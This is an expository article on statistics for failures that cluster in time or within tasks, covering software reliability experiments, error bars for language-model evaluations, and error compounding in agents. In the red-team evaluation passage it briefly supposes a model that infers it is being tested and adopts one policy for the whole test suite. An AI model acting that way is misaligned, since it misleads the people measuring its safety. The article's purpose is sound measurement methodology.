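After a clustered failure mode first occurs, it usually recurs quickly. In the two-state model, the chance of another failure within five requests of a failure is 88%, compared with 0.5% for independent trials at the same rate. For a team trying to reproduce a fault, the main practical benefit of clustering is that the best time to collect more examples is immediately after the first.

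When failures cluster, waiting for confirmation adds relatively little delay. Suppose a team ignores single failures and acts on the third. In the two-state model, the median wait is about 7,250 requests for the first failure and 8,800 for the third, because the first burst contains at least three failures in 82% of cases. With independent trials, the median wait is about 690 requests for the first failure and 2,700 for the third, nearly four times as long. The clustered mode still takes longer to reach its third failure, but most of that wait comes before the first.

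Clustering can make a system fail much sooner if the system tolerates isolated errors but not several in a row. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues studied software that controls a physical process, where the equipment can usually withstand a short burst of errors. They argue that system failure must be defined by what the software does over successive runs, and that the correlation between runs then becomes an important factor. An alert that goes off after three consecutive failures shows how large the effect can be. With independent trials and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the first alert takes about a billion requests on average. In the two-state model, with the same long-run failure rate and the clock started at an arbitrary moment, it takes about 17,000. The alert comes sooner because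 clustering makes three failures in a row more likely.

The starting point matters just as much. If counting starts at the trigger of a bad spell, such as a faulty release or a document the assistant can't read properly, the chance of a failure in the first 20 requests is about 95%, while the estimate that assumes independence is 2%. Nearly all of the remaining 5% comes from spells that end without a failure. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from knowing about the trigger. An analyst who knew that half the requests after it would fail could use that rate, assume independence, and also predict an early failure, so the error lies in applying the long-run rate to a period known to be unusual.

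Starting a task is a milder kind of trigger. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into segments and finds that, when the reasoning goes wrong, the first invalid segment usually comes early. This suggests that the hazard is highest near the start of a task, but two other effects would also make the first error appear early. Even with a constant hazard, the first failure is more likely to fall on the first segment than on any later one, because it can fall on a later segment only if all the earlier ones were valid. The study also finds that incorrect attempts become much longer after the first error, which makes the error look earlier if its position is measured as a share of the whole attempt. Counting segments from the start and comparing the results with a constant hazard would separate these explanations.

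A failure mode that is rare overall can be frequent for the people it affects. In the example with scanned forms, the pooled failure rate of 5% implies an average wait of 20 requests for the first failure. Users with scanned forms have a failure rate of 41% and wait 2.4 requests on average, while other users wait 100. Nearly every user with scanned forms sees a failure in a sitting of 12 requests. A customer support team that hears mainly from these users will learn about the problem quickly.

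Across all users, the pooled rate predicts that 46% of sittings contain at least one failure, but the true share is 20%. A tester who picks one user at random and waits for a failure will usually wait longer than the pooled rate predicts, even though failures come sooner than predicted for an affected user of the same assistant.

### Experiments with inputs that move in small steps

Software engineers studied this question long before language models. *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) observed that successive software failures could easily be dependent in practice, and that much of the published work on reliability models did not seriously address this. The most direct experiments used programs from PODS, the Project on Diverse Software, in which several teams wrote the same program so that researchers could compare their faults.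 *PODS revisited* (Bishop and Pullen, 1988) concluded from the known faults in these programs that the usual assumption of a constant failure probability was doubtful.

*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) describes and extends the experiments. The experiments used two Fortran programs, written to a UK Atomic Energy Authority specification, that determined when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Each trial was one cycle, in which a program read a set of measurements and produced an output. The researchers already knew the faults in both programs, so they could run each program and record when it failed.

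The experiments used two kinds of input. In the first, each measurement took a random value from its whole range on every cycle, independently of the cycle before. In the second, each measurement followed a random walk, moving on every cycle by a random step that was a small percentage of its range. The second was meant to be more realistic, because a reactor's temperature does not jump across its full range from one reading to the next.

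The long-run failure rates were very similar under the two kinds of input, but the waits between failures differed. With independent inputs, the lengths of runs of successes fitted a constant failure rate. With small steps, they fitted a power law, in which the chance of a run lasting exactly n cycles was proportional to n^(−k), with k between 1.2 and 1.8 depending on the fault. The hazard was high just after the program recovered from a failure and then fell quickly. A test with independent inputs would therefore have given roughly the right failure rate but a misleading idea of how long the program would run before failing.

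Even with independent inputs, only about half the faults produced runs of failures that fitted a constant rate. Similar inputs could not have caused the departure in the other half. Bishop explains that those faults damaged the program's internal state, the variables it carries from one cycle to the next, and so affected later cycles, much as an agent's mistake stays in its transcript.

The small-step results have a geometric explanation. Each set of measurements is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and a fault makes the program fail in some region of that space. For each fault, Bishop plotted 15 two-dimensional slices through the space around a failure, and found that all 30 faults occupied connected regions, often angular and elongated. Just after a failure, the inputs are still near the failure region and can easily re-enter it. The longer the program succeeds, the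 farther the inputs have probably moved from that region.

A coin-tossing game produces a curve of similar shape. If each toss moves a marker one step left or right, the chance that it first returns to its starting point after n tosses falls roughly as n^(−1.5), an exponent near the middle of the observed range. The game cannot be the whole explanation, because it has no boundaries and its mean return time is infinite. Real measurements are bounded, so the distance from the faulty region stops growing once the inputs have had time to wander across their full range, which takes about 100 cycles when a typical step is 10% of that range. Further experiments confirmed that the hazard levels off at that point, at a value much lower than the long-run failure rate. The hazard in the two-state model levels off in the same way after the first few successes.

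In one simulation, the faulty region filled 10% of the input space and each step between inputs was at most 3% of the range. Runs of successes averaged over 100 cycles, compared with nine if the inputs had been independent. A program that had already succeeded for 100 cycles could expect more than 1,000 further successes, and that expected number eventually rose above 5,000. Failures still made up a tenth of all cycles, so runs of failures were longer too, averaging more than 11 cycles.

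Even at a fixed failure rate, the wait depends on the size of the steps and the shape of the faulty region. With small steps, halving the step size roughly doubles the average length of runs of both successes and failures, so their ratio stays the same. A region with a large surface is easier to hit than a compact one of the same volume. Bishop points out that, as a consequence, a program may work well while conditions are stable and start to fail when they change quickly, for example when an aircraft aborts a landing. The effect of step size also suggests that testers can shorten tests by moving the inputs in larger steps than usual and then scaling up the measured waits, provided the steps are not so large that they jump over the faulty region.

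The hazard does not always fall when inputs change in small steps. If the inputs follow a fixed path, Bishop expects the chance of failure to rise with each success, because the program is getting closer to an input that makes it fail. A conversation that grows steadily towards the maximum length a model can read might behave like this, so a long run of successes would be a poor reason to expect the next turn to succeed.

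It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. A user's follow-up question usually stays close to the previous one, which resembles a small step, whereas the unrelated prompts in a test suite resemble independent inputs. If failing prompts form connected regions, a team can estimate the failure rate correctly from the suite and still misjudge the wait. But the experiments covered only two small programs, and Bishop admits that many of the faults were large, found during development and not typical of those that survive into use. The analogy is reasonable but needs testing on conversation logs.

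The random walk also leaves out feedback, because the program's output did not influence its next input. Miller (1993), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, considers software that steers a spacecraft to a landing, where the output does affect later inputs. An error can lead to inputs that correct software would never encounter, which makes the chance of failing on a typical cycle hard to define. He proposes treating the whole mission as the unit and estimating the probability of events within it, such as an error followed by a recovery. Time is then measured from the start of the mission, and independent repetitions of the mission are independent trials even when the cycles within each one are dependent.

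The following table gives the direction of the effect for each observer. The independent estimate always uses the long-run failure rate of the whole system.

| Observer | Where the clock starts | Sooner or later than the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Team watching live traffic for a first failure | An arbitrary moment | Later: mean wait of 10,500 requests against 1,000 |
| Reviewer reading randomly chosen traces | Any trace | The same |
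| Team waiting for a repeat | The first sighting | Usually sooner: median of 2 requests against 693, with the same mean |
| Team that acts on the third sighting | An arbitrary moment | Later: median of 8,800 requests against 2,700, but soon after the first sighting |
| Team whose alert needs three failures in a row | An arbitrary moment | Much sooner: 17,000 requests against a billion |
| Team watching after a faulty release | The release | Sooner: 95% chance of a failure within 20 requests against 2% |
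| User with scanned forms | The user's first request | Sooner: 2.4 requests against 20 |
| User without scanned forms | The user's first request | Later: 100 requests against 20 |
| Agent whose failures set off others | The start of a new task | Later: 200 steps against 100 |
| Operator of a program whose inputs move in small steps | After 100 successful cycles | Later: over 1,000 further successes against 9 |

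## Failure rates, error bars and tests that find nothing

If a team sees no failures in n independent requests, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 requests, the bound is 0.1%. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n, where f is the failure rate, and it falls to 5% when f is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

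This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3%.

For 3,000 clean requests the bound is 1 in 1,000, which is the long-run rate of the two-state model. But 3,000 consecutive requests from that model contain no failure about 75% of the time, compared with the 5% the rule assumes. If the true rate were slightly above 1 in 1,000, a team relying on the rule would wrongly exclude it in about three tests out of four, instead of one in 20.

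The rule still works if we apply it to bursts, which arrive almost independently. With no burst in 3,000 requests, the burst rate is at most 3 in 3,000. Bursts in this model average 10.5 failures, so the failure rate is at most 31.5 in 3,000, or about 1%, which is about ten times the original bound. The new bound also depends on the average burst size, which the team cannot measure from a log with no failures. The team has to take that number from older logs, a similar product or an assumption.

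A long run of tests without a failure can even weaken the case for reliability. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show this with the Klotz model, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. They imagine an assessor who is 75% sure that a safety system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and who wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. They compute the lowest confidence in the 1-in-10,000 bound that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs after a run of successes. That confidence rises with every success if the assessor assumes the tests are independent, but eventually falls if the assessor has any suspicion that outcomes are positively correlated.

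The fall comes from comparing two explanations for the clean run. Software that fails independently on 1 demand in 100,000 has about a 0.005% chance of succeeding a million times in a row. Software that misses the target but always repeats its previous outcome has a 99.99% chance, because its first outcome determines all the rest. A long enough clean run therefore favours the explanation in which the software misses the target. Some failures can help, since software that fails and then recovers is not always repeating its previous outcome.

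Salako and Zhao's result assumes the worst beliefs that the assessor has not excluded, so it is much less worrying for an assessor who can rule out perfect repetition. But testers of language models can create perfect repetition by accident, for example by sending one prompt 1,000 times to a model that always picks its most probable continuation.

The same arithmetic applies when developers test a model for harmful answers, with each adversarial prompt as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 such prompts. If the harm rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 299 independent prompts is below 5%, so AdvBench is large enough to detect that rate. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. A clean result is also weak evidence of improvement at such low rates. It is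 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as at half that rate, so it hardly changes the odds between the two.

Kaur derives these results for approximately independent trials, but prompts that reword the same few requests many times are not independent. If 520 prompts gave only as much information as 100 independent ones, a model with a 1% harm rate would pass 37% of the time instead of 0.5%. Kaur also considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole suite. All 520 answers then depend on one decision, and a larger suite would reveal little more about how the model behaves elsewhere.

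### Why there are two corrections

In the two-state model, the effective sample size is the number of requests divided by a design effect of about 20, but the correction for a clean log was 10.5. Both numbers are right, because the design effect applies to the variance of the estimated failure rate, while the 10.5 applies to the upper bound on that rate when the log contains no failures.

Suppose that half of all bursts contain one failure and the other half contain 20. The average burst then has 10.5 failures, which is the correction factor for a log with no failures, where only the number of bursts matters. The variance of the estimated rate also depends on burst sizes, because a burst of 20 adds 20 times as much to the failure count as a burst of one, and variance depends on the square of that amount. The correction factor for the variance is therefore about 19.

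Each correction gives wrong answers when used in place of the other. For 3,000 requests in the two-state model, dividing by 10.5 gives 286 effective trials and the correct 75% chance of seeing no failures. Dividing by 20 gives 150 effective trials and an 86% chance, which makes the test look weaker than it is. For 100,000 requests, the expected number of failures is 100, with a standard deviation of about 45, compared with 10 if the requests were independent. Using 10.5 instead of 20 would give a standard deviation of 32 and make the error bars too narrow.

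### Four remedies

An analyst rarely knows the design effect in advance and has to estimate the uncertainty from the log. The four usual methods all rely on units that are roughly independent of one another, such as conversations, and differ in how they handle the trials inside each unit.

A log might contain 20 conversations with ten turns each, where each turn is a trial. Four conversations have five failures each, and the other 16 have none. The failure rate is 20 in 200, or 10%. If the turns were independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about 6% to 14%.

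**One observation per conversation or user.** The analyst computes the share of failed turns in each conversation and treats the 20 shares as the sample. Four of them are 0.5 and 16 are 0. Their mean is still 10%, but the standard error is 4.6 points, more than twice the estimate that assumes independent turns. This method suits claims about whole conversations and needs no special software. If conversations differ in length, the mean still counts them equally, so it can differ from the failure rate per turn.

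Treating each conversation as one trial is also the safest choice when the log contains no failures. If all 200 turns had succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate per turn. The exact version of the same calculation, applied to the 20 conversations, gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of conversations that contain a failure.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant that a company would accept only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures per billing conversation were below 2.5%. A test of 119 independent conversations with no serious failures would meet that standard, however many turns they contained, provided they represented the customers who would use the assistant.

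**Cluster-robust standard errors.** This method keeps every turn and corrects the standard error afterwards. The analyst subtracts the overall failure rate from each outcome, adds up the results within each conversation, and sums the squares of these totals. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of turns, is the standard error. In the example, each of the four bad conversations totals 5 − 1 = 4, and each of the others totals 0 − 1 = −1. The squares add up to 4 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 80, and √80 / 200 is 4.5 points. The design effect is (4.5 / 2.1)², or about 4.4, so the 200 turns give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

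The method handles conversations of unequal length and estimates the failure rate per turn directly. It infers the variation between conversations from the data, so with only a handful of them it tends to give error bars that are too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied it to evaluations of Anthropic models, with groups of related questions in place of conversations. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

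These ratios depend on both the size of the group and how strongly answers within it agree, so it is better to measure them than to guess. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does the calculation for tables of scored items.

**Cluster bootstrap.** A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. The cluster version draws whole conversations with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the failure rate from all their turns. In the example, a resample of 20 conversations usually contains one to eight bad ones. The middle 95% of the resampled rates runs from 2.5% to 20%, compared with 6% to 14% if the turns are treated as independent.

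The bootstrap is most useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the median, but it also works for differences between treatments. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, used it to compare ways of retrying failed software repairs. An agent had failed 181 times on 52 programming tasks, and the researchers retried each failure under five conditions, four of which gave the agent some record of what had gone wrong.

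Whether a retry succeeded depended heavily on which failure was being retried. All five retries failed for 63 failures and all five succeeded for 17. If the retries had been independent at the observed success rates, all five would have failed for about 19 failures and succeeded for one.

Ye and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's failures and retries together. The plain retry repaired 29.8% of the failures, and the records raised that by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The 95% intervals for these gains spanned −2.3 to +19.1 points, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers resampled the 11 software projects instead, the highest upper limit rose to 24.8 points. A third of the failures came from a single project, so it is hard to say whether tasks or projects are the right level for resampling.

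An analyst can use a block bootstrap when a log has no natural groups, as with a stream of requests from thousands of users to one server. This means cutting the log into blocks of consecutive requests, drawing blocks with replacement until the resampled log is as long as the original, and recomputing the rate. The blocks must be much longer than a burst, because the resampling treats the two parts of a split burst as independent. For the two-state model, blocks of ten requests would give a standard error about half the correct size. Blocks of 100 would give one about 10% too small, and blocks of 1,000 would be nearly right.

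Using longer blocks leaves fewer to resample. A log of 100,000 requests contains 100 blocks of 1,000, and only about ten contain a bad spell, so the estimated standard error is itself uncertain. Block resampling also assumes that the process stays the same throughout the log, so a release that changes the failure rate halfway through will distort the result.

Cluster-robust standard errors and both bootstraps don't work when a log contains no failures. Every resample of such a log also contains no failures, so the estimated standard error is zero, which would imply certainty that the system never fails.

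None of these methods can correct for a badly chosen unit. If each user contributes several conversations, grouping by conversation ignores what those conversations have in common. Zhao lists other things requests may share, including incidents, caches, serving routes and the version of the documents a system searches. He recommends recording conversation boundaries, request order and the relevant user and service identifiers, because an analyst cannot group by something the log omits.

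### Random samples and consecutive ones

The order of requests matters much less if the team can choose which ones to read. A reviewer who picks 3,000 requests at random from a very large log with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of finding no failures, even if the failures come in bursts.

When a reviewer samples requests at random from the log, the randomness comes from the reviewer's choice, not from the system. Shuffling the log first would remove all clustering in time without changing the chance of finding any given number of failures. The rule of three is therefore valid for the share of requests in the log that failed. If the reviewer instead reads the last 3,000 requests, the result depends on whether a burst of failures happened to fall among them.

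Reading random stretches gives reviewers the surrounding requests they often need to understand a failure, but it loses most of the advantage of sampling isolated requests at random. In the two-state model, 30 random stretches of 100 requests would all be free of failures about 71% of the time, barely better than the 75% for one stretch of 3,000. Each stretch is longer than a typical bad spell, so the requests in it still fail together. Random stretches do help if the failure rate drifts slowly, since they cover the whole period. They also let reviewers see how long bursts last, which isolated requests don't.

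Random sampling has the same problem if the reviewer draws conversations and reads every turn in them. Only the conversations are then a random sample, so the analyst needs to group the turns by conversation.

A random sample of June's requests estimates June's failure rate, but even reading every request in June would not determine July's. In the two-state model, a month of 100,000 requests has 100 failures on average with a standard deviation of 45, so two months under identical conditions could easily have 60 and 140. If a new model or a new group of customers arrives in July, a larger sample from June would not show how the change affects the failure rate. Zhao recommends that a reliability claim identify the service version, the users and the method of judging failures, and state which changes require a new assessment. Forecasts beyond the sampled period need further assumptions about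 how the future resembles the past.

### Turns in a conversation and separate missions

Two studies of language model systems seem to conflict on whether dependence is a serious problem. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, found dependence between turns in long conversations. The data were 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four assistants (ChatGPT, Deepseek, Gemini and Claude). They contained 11,639 turn pairs, each a user's message and the reply, with 11 to 507 pairs per conversation. Schessl computed 66 metrics for each pair, such as how far its meaning had moved from the previous pair's. A language model had labelled each pair for three features, including whether the assistant's reply was manipulative.

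Schessl first tested whether each metric was correlated with each label by pooling all the turn pairs as if they were independent. After he corrected for the number of combinations tested, 81 correlations were significant. He then applied two stricter tests to these, one based on effective sample size and the other on resampling whole conversations. He calls the second a block bootstrap, but it is the cluster bootstrap described above. Only 47 correlations passed both tests, and the other 34 (42%) failed at least one.

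For the first of the stricter tests he used the formula

effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between a metric's values in adjacent turn pairs. The fastest-changing metrics had a ρ of 0.057, and their 11,639 pairs were worth 10,394 independent ones. Running totals had a ρ of 0.928, because each value includes all the earlier ones, and their effective sample size was only 435.

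Dependence between turns is most harmful in short conversations. With a ρ of 0.8, a conversation of 30 turn pairs provides about as much information as 3.3 independent pairs, too few to support any conclusion about its individual turns. A hundred such conversations would be equivalent to about 330 independent pairs, so short conversations are still useful in large numbers. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers that report statistics on conversation turns and found that 26 did not correct for this dependence.

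The effective sample size formula is rough because it uses only the correlation between adjacent turns and assumes that this fades by the same factor at every step. In the two-state model, it would give a design effect of 2.8 instead of 20, because the correlation there starts out modest and fades slowly. The formula can also overcorrect. Two series produce inflated correlations only if both are persistent, so a slowly changing metric compared with randomly scattered labels needs no correction. Schessl's paper wrongly predicts about 70% false positives in that case.

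Resampling conversations avoids both problems, but it treats the conversations as independent even though only five people took part. The 42% might therefore be too high or too low. The lost correlations are also not all false, since a stricter test discards some real effects. In 50 conversations that Schessl had set aside, 25 of the 44 correlations that had survived the correction appeared again, compared with nine of the 30 that had not survived it.

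Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured dependence between separate missions, which were short retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy. Ordinary code rather than a language model scored the results. For each of 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, they computed the autocorrelation of failures in run order, up to ten missions apart. The largest design effect was about 1.15, which would make error bars that assume independence only 7% too narrow. Many were below 1.

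The same study found very strong dependence between the failures of agents working on the same mission. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and the mission succeeded only if both met their requirements. When both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small, one failed 39.4% of 6,000 missions and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%.

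How much this matters depends on the second agent's role. If it were meant to catch the first agent's mistakes, so that the system failed only when both agents did, adding it would have reduced the failure rate only from 39.4% to 36.3%. In the handoff, both agents had to succeed, so the dependence helped. Multiplying their success rates predicts that 38% of missions would succeed, but 60% did.

In a handoff, the second agent receives the first one's errors, which can be enough to make both fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran groups of agents that never saw one another's work. When two of these agents ran the same model, both failed in 83–85% of the missions that at least one failed, compared with 90% in the handoff. Replacing the second agent in the handoff with a different company's model lowered this overlap to 79%. Some missions were probably hard for any model, which would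 explain why so much dependence remained.

The low serial dependence between missions is compatible with the strong joint failure of agents within a mission. Two agents on one mission share the task and often the model, and in a handoff they share some of the text. Successive missions share much less, because each starts fresh on a different task. The researchers also assigned tasks by a scrambled function of the mission's identifier, which mixed easy and hard tasks throughout the run.

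Schessl's turns resemble the two agents on one mission because each turn responds to the earlier ones. The 12,000 verdicts on the two Mistral agents had a correlation of 0.92 within each pair, which gives a design effect of 1.92 and an effective sample size of about 6,300. That is close to the number of missions, so using one verdict per mission would lose almost no information.

The low design effect between missions applies to the conditions of that experiment, which ran for about four hours on one day. Stopping the sum at ten missions also misses some slow dependence. In the two-state model, it would give a design effect of about 8.6 instead of 20, which would still have been easy to notice. A fault that lasted the whole run could have raised every mission's failure rate equally and left the autocorrelation near zero.

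## Errors that follow errors within one conversation or task

Steps within one task have far more in common than separate tasks do. A language model predicts each token from the text in its input, which includes what it has already written. After a few dozen steps, an agent is reading mostly its own commands and their results. In this section a trial is a token, a step or a turn, and an error on one trial becomes part of the input to the next.

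Suppose a coding agent wrongly assumes that a project stores its data in one database when it uses another. The assumption stays in the transcript, the agent writes three files to match it, and those files look like evidence that it was right. A mistake can also do damage outside the transcript. If the agent deletes a configuration file, later commands will fail even if somebody removes the deletion from the transcript. A loop can start from the transcript alone, like the repeated calls in Gumaan's experiments.

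Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use "self-conditioning" for the kind of self-excitation in which a model makes more mistakes after reading its own earlier ones. They suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors. The ability to predict likely continuations also lets a model pick up a pattern from a few correct examples in its prompt.

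Errors can also cluster within a task because the task is hard throughout. In *IDE-Bench*, Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five attempts at each of 80 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 83.75% of the tasks on its first attempt and 86.25% at least once in five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved practically all the tasks within five attempts, so it must have kept failing the same ones. Differences between tasks accounted for about 80% of the variance in its outcomes, compared with 33% for DeepSeek V3.2.

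The input also grows with every step, and models tend to do worse on long inputs regardless of content. Finally, an early choice can leave an agent in a state that is harder to work from, as with the agent that deleted its configuration file. Testing each of these explanations requires a separate comparison.

| Explanation | Why errors come together | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | The model reads its mistakes and makes more | Histories of equal length, with and without mistakes |
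| Task difficulty | Some tasks, or parts of a task, are hard at every step | Repeated runs of one model on one task |
| Growing context | Longer inputs make later steps less accurate | Short and long histories, both free of errors |
| Drift from a workable path | An early choice makes later steps harder | Copies of one run, continued from before and after the choice |

### A constant chance of failure

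If errors are independent, the chance of completing a task of n steps without an error is (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error at each step. Sinha and colleagues solve this for the task length at which that chance falls to s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e). Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the length that an agent completes without an error half the time from 69 steps to 693. In their tests of 2025 models, GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, which would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step if its steps were independent.

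The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and defined each task's length as the time it took a human. Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task takes a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares it. The agent's half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

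Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents and compared them with the log-logistic curves METR had fitted. He judged the exponential better for some agents, worse for others, and about as good overall. He prefers it because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. He ran no formal test of fit and says somebody should.

If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had tested by then, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

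A log-logistic curve through those two lengths is almost exactly 1 / (1 + t/59), where t is the task length in minutes. It stays close to Ord's exponential for tasks of up to about an hour, but for a four-hour task the exponential predicts 6% success and the log-logistic curve predicts 20%. For an eight-hour task, they predict 0.4% and 11%.

The second curve implies a failure rate per minute that falls as tasks get longer. Uneven difficulty across tasks is enough to explain this, even if the agent doesn't improve as it works. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate per minute, and these rates are exponentially distributed across tasks with a mean of 1 in 59. Averaging the success rates over the tasks then gives exactly 1 / (1 + t/59). Ord raises a similar possibility for METR's human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would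 put them near 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes, or the curve may only look flat because it averages over people of different ability.

METR's data record whether an agent passed each task, but not when it went wrong. Ord's half-life therefore describes how success varies with task length, and the same curve could arise even if the failure rate rose or fell during a run.

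The hazard, meaning the chance of a first error at a given step in a run that has had none so far, could fall or rise as the run goes on. It would fall if the riskiest steps were the first ones, where an agent works out what the task requires. The measured hazard can fall even if it's constant within each run, because runs with a low failure rate make up a growing share of those still free of errors. The hazard would rise if longer inputs made the model less accurate, or if the task required it to remember more and more.

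Self-conditioning, like other self-excitation, does not change the wait for the first error, so it belongs on neither list. It can still be mistaken for a rising hazard. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step while its history is clean, and a 20% chance at each step after its first error. The hazard of a first error stays at 1%, but the error rate averaged over all runs climbs from 1% at the first step to 13% at the hundredth, because more and more runs have already had an error.

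### Do correlated errors make long tasks exponentially worse?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that errors within a task are positively correlated, and that this makes long tasks exponentially worse. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four bands of length, from under 5 minutes of human work to over 2 hours, with three attempts per task. With a basic agent program, the average success rate was 76% on the short tasks, 60% on the medium ones, 51% on the long ones and 52% on the very long ones. They conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if steps failed independently, and attribute this to the correlation.

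Their derivation correctly gives the variance of the number of errors in n steps as n × e × (1 − e) + n × (n − 1) × c, where c is the covariance between the errors at any two steps. The variance therefore grows much faster with n when c is positive. They then make a sign error in stating that the chance of a clean run is at most exp(−e × n − c × n × (n − 1) / 2), which puts it below the independent value.

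Suppose a task has two steps that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Now suppose that the second step fails half the time when the first one does, while its overall failure rate stays at 10%. Both steps then fail in 5% of runs, only the first fails in 5%, and only the second fails in 5%, so both succeed in the remaining 85%. The covariance between the failures is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.04, and the formula in *Beyond pass@1* gives a maximum success rate of 79%, which is lower than the true rate of 85%.

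For two steps, the chance of a clean run is (1 − e)² + c, where e is the error rate per step and c is the covariance between errors on the two steps, so a positive covariance raises it. The same holds over any number of steps, provided that after a clean record so far the next step is at least as safe as an average step. Correlation concentrates the same number of errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation over reducing the error rate alone. But if the error rate stayed the same, less correlation would make clean runs rarer.

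Their intuition is reasonable if something else is held fixed. An agent that persists in a mistake makes more errors in total than one that recovers, so it succeeds less often on tasks where recovery is possible. The benchmark's tasks allow recovery, since most of the grading checked the files the agent left behind, and a run could include errors and still pass. But this is an argument about recovery, which the formula for clean runs doesn't describe.

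The data don't show a general excess of failures on long tasks either. *Beyond pass@1* cites Qwen3 30B as evidence of one. That model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so if a long task counts as four times the length of a short one, a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, success on long tasks. The model managed 22%. By the same rule, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63% against a predicted 30%, and DeepSeek V3 scored 85% against a predicted 74%. Only Qwen3 30B and, by two points, GLM-4.5 Air did worse.

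A rising hazard would make success fall faster than a constant hazard predicts, and it would explain the two exceptions better than correlated errors do. It would also fit the medium tasks, where six of the ten models scored below the prediction for a task twice as long, one of them only slightly. But it can't explain the overall pattern, in which the success rate drops early and then levels off. The very long tasks take a human at least 24 times as long as the short ones. At that length, a constant hazard per human minute would give DeepSeek V3 a success rate of about 17%, but it scored 80%.

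The time a task takes a person is probably a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Some document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. As tasks got longer, partial-credit scores hardly changed in document processing but fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering.

GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of a task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues call this a direct fingerprint of correlated errors, but it looks more like a difference in difficulty. A run that stalls on its first part has had little time for errors to build on one another, and the first part of a very long task is probably harder than that of a short one. The test program also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or repeated a call too often, so these limits may have caused some late failures.

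### Putting errors into the history

The most direct way to test self-conditioning is to write errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model looked up a word's number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance. Accuracy at each turn also fell as the conversation went on.

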